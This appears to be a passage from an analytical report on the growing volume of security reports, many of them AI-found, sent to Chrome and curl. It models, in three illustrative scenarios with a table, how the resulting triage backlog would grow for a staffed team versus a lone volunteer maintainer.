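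By Gamblin's count, Chrome published 252 CVEs from January to April, up from 52 in the same months of 2025. Versions 149 and 150 then fixed an average of over 500 security bugs each, while one version in November fixed 204. Chrome's releases have been more frequent since September, including a late October update that fixed 52 flaws, so the figures per version can't show whether the monthly total has fallen.

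**Curl** has had more reports, but most of the new ones are about minor problems. Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in May. By late June, the project had published 18 CVEs for one release, a record, according to AISLE (2026). AISLE is a company whose own AI system found six of them, including the oldest security flaw anyone has reported in curl. In the November batch from OSS Scanner, 80% of the claimed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs. The average was about 43% in reports earlier in the year, when curl was less strict about what it called a vulnerability. Stenberg calls the findings mostly theoretical because no user had ever run into them, and says curl may reconsider taking part if they stay this trivial.

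So curl may be running out of serious flaws without running out of reports. Stenberg describes AI models trying strange combinations of curl's many options, and the number of possible combinations is almost infinite. Maintainers can't ignore the minor reports, because if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and another organisation will issue one. Since 26 October the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg expects this to spread the work rather than reduce the work per report.

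On this evidence, the backlog looks unlikely to shrink in the next few months. After that, the evidence from Firefox supports the expectation of continued growth, while the evidence from curl suggests that the danger may decline well before the workload does.

### Three scenarios for two projects

The following scenarios compare a well-staffed project with a single volunteer over a year. The numbers are invented unless a source is cited.

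- Each report takes five hours of human work, the middle of Robinson's range, from first reading to a merged fix or a rejection.
- The well-staffed project has five people who each spend 10 hours a week on security, so it can handle 10 reports a week. The volunteer has five hours a week and can handle one.
- Both start with no backlog, then receive 40% more than they can handle: 14 reports a week for the team and 1.4 for the volunteer.
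- Reports arrive evenly, and nobody drops any.

In the **surge**, the higher arrival rate lasts 26 weeks, then falls to 5 reports a week for the well-staffed project and 0.5 for the volunteer. In **steady overload**, the higher rate lasts all year. In both scenarios, the well-staffed project borrows enough colleagues to handle 15 reports a week after 13 weeks and keeps them, while the volunteer gets no help.

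In the **automated relief** scenario, arrivals also stay high all year, and neither project adds people. Both spend 40 hours during the first 13 weeks setting up machine checks. From then on, each report takes three hours instead of five, a 40% reduction like the one respondents reported in the Linux Foundation survey.

| Scenario | Well-staffed: largest backlog | Well-staffed: after a year | Volunteer: largest backlog | Volunteer: after a year |
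|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 52 | 0 (cleared in week 30) | 10 | 0 (cleared in week 47) |
| Steady overload | 52 | 13 and falling | 21 | 21 and rising |
| Automated relief | 60 | 0 (cleared in week 36) | 13 | 3 (cleared in week 63) |

The volunteer's backlog is only 21 reports, but at one report a week that is almost five months of work. Automation also takes longer to help the volunteer than the team, because setting up the checks takes 40 hours, which is less than a week's work for the team but eight weeks' work for one person with five hours a week. If an outside engineer set up the checks, the volunteer would save those eight weeks and the backlog would clear in week 33.

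The most important assumption is the time per report. At two hours, the volunteer could handle 2.5 reports a week and would have no lasting backlog in any scenario. At eight hours, steady overload would leave 40 unhandled reports after a year. Robinson's range therefore covers both no lasting backlog and one the volunteer could never clear. A project would learn more from timing its next 20 reports than from any forecast of CVE totals.

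The well-staffed project's result assumes that it can borrow people who are useful immediately and that demand won't rise further. If arrivals doubled to 28 a week, even the enlarged team would fall behind by 13 a week, or 676 a year. Many projects couldn't afford the extra people. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites the Apache Software Foundation as an example of an organization that relies on volunteers and sponsors. Apache took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income.

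The volunteer's hours could also fall below what the table assumes. If exhaustion cut them from five a week to four, the backlog under steady overload would reach 31 after a year instead of 21. Even at five hours a week, a single batch of 45 findings, the size of curl's, would fill all of the volunteer's security time for 45 weeks if nothing else arrived.
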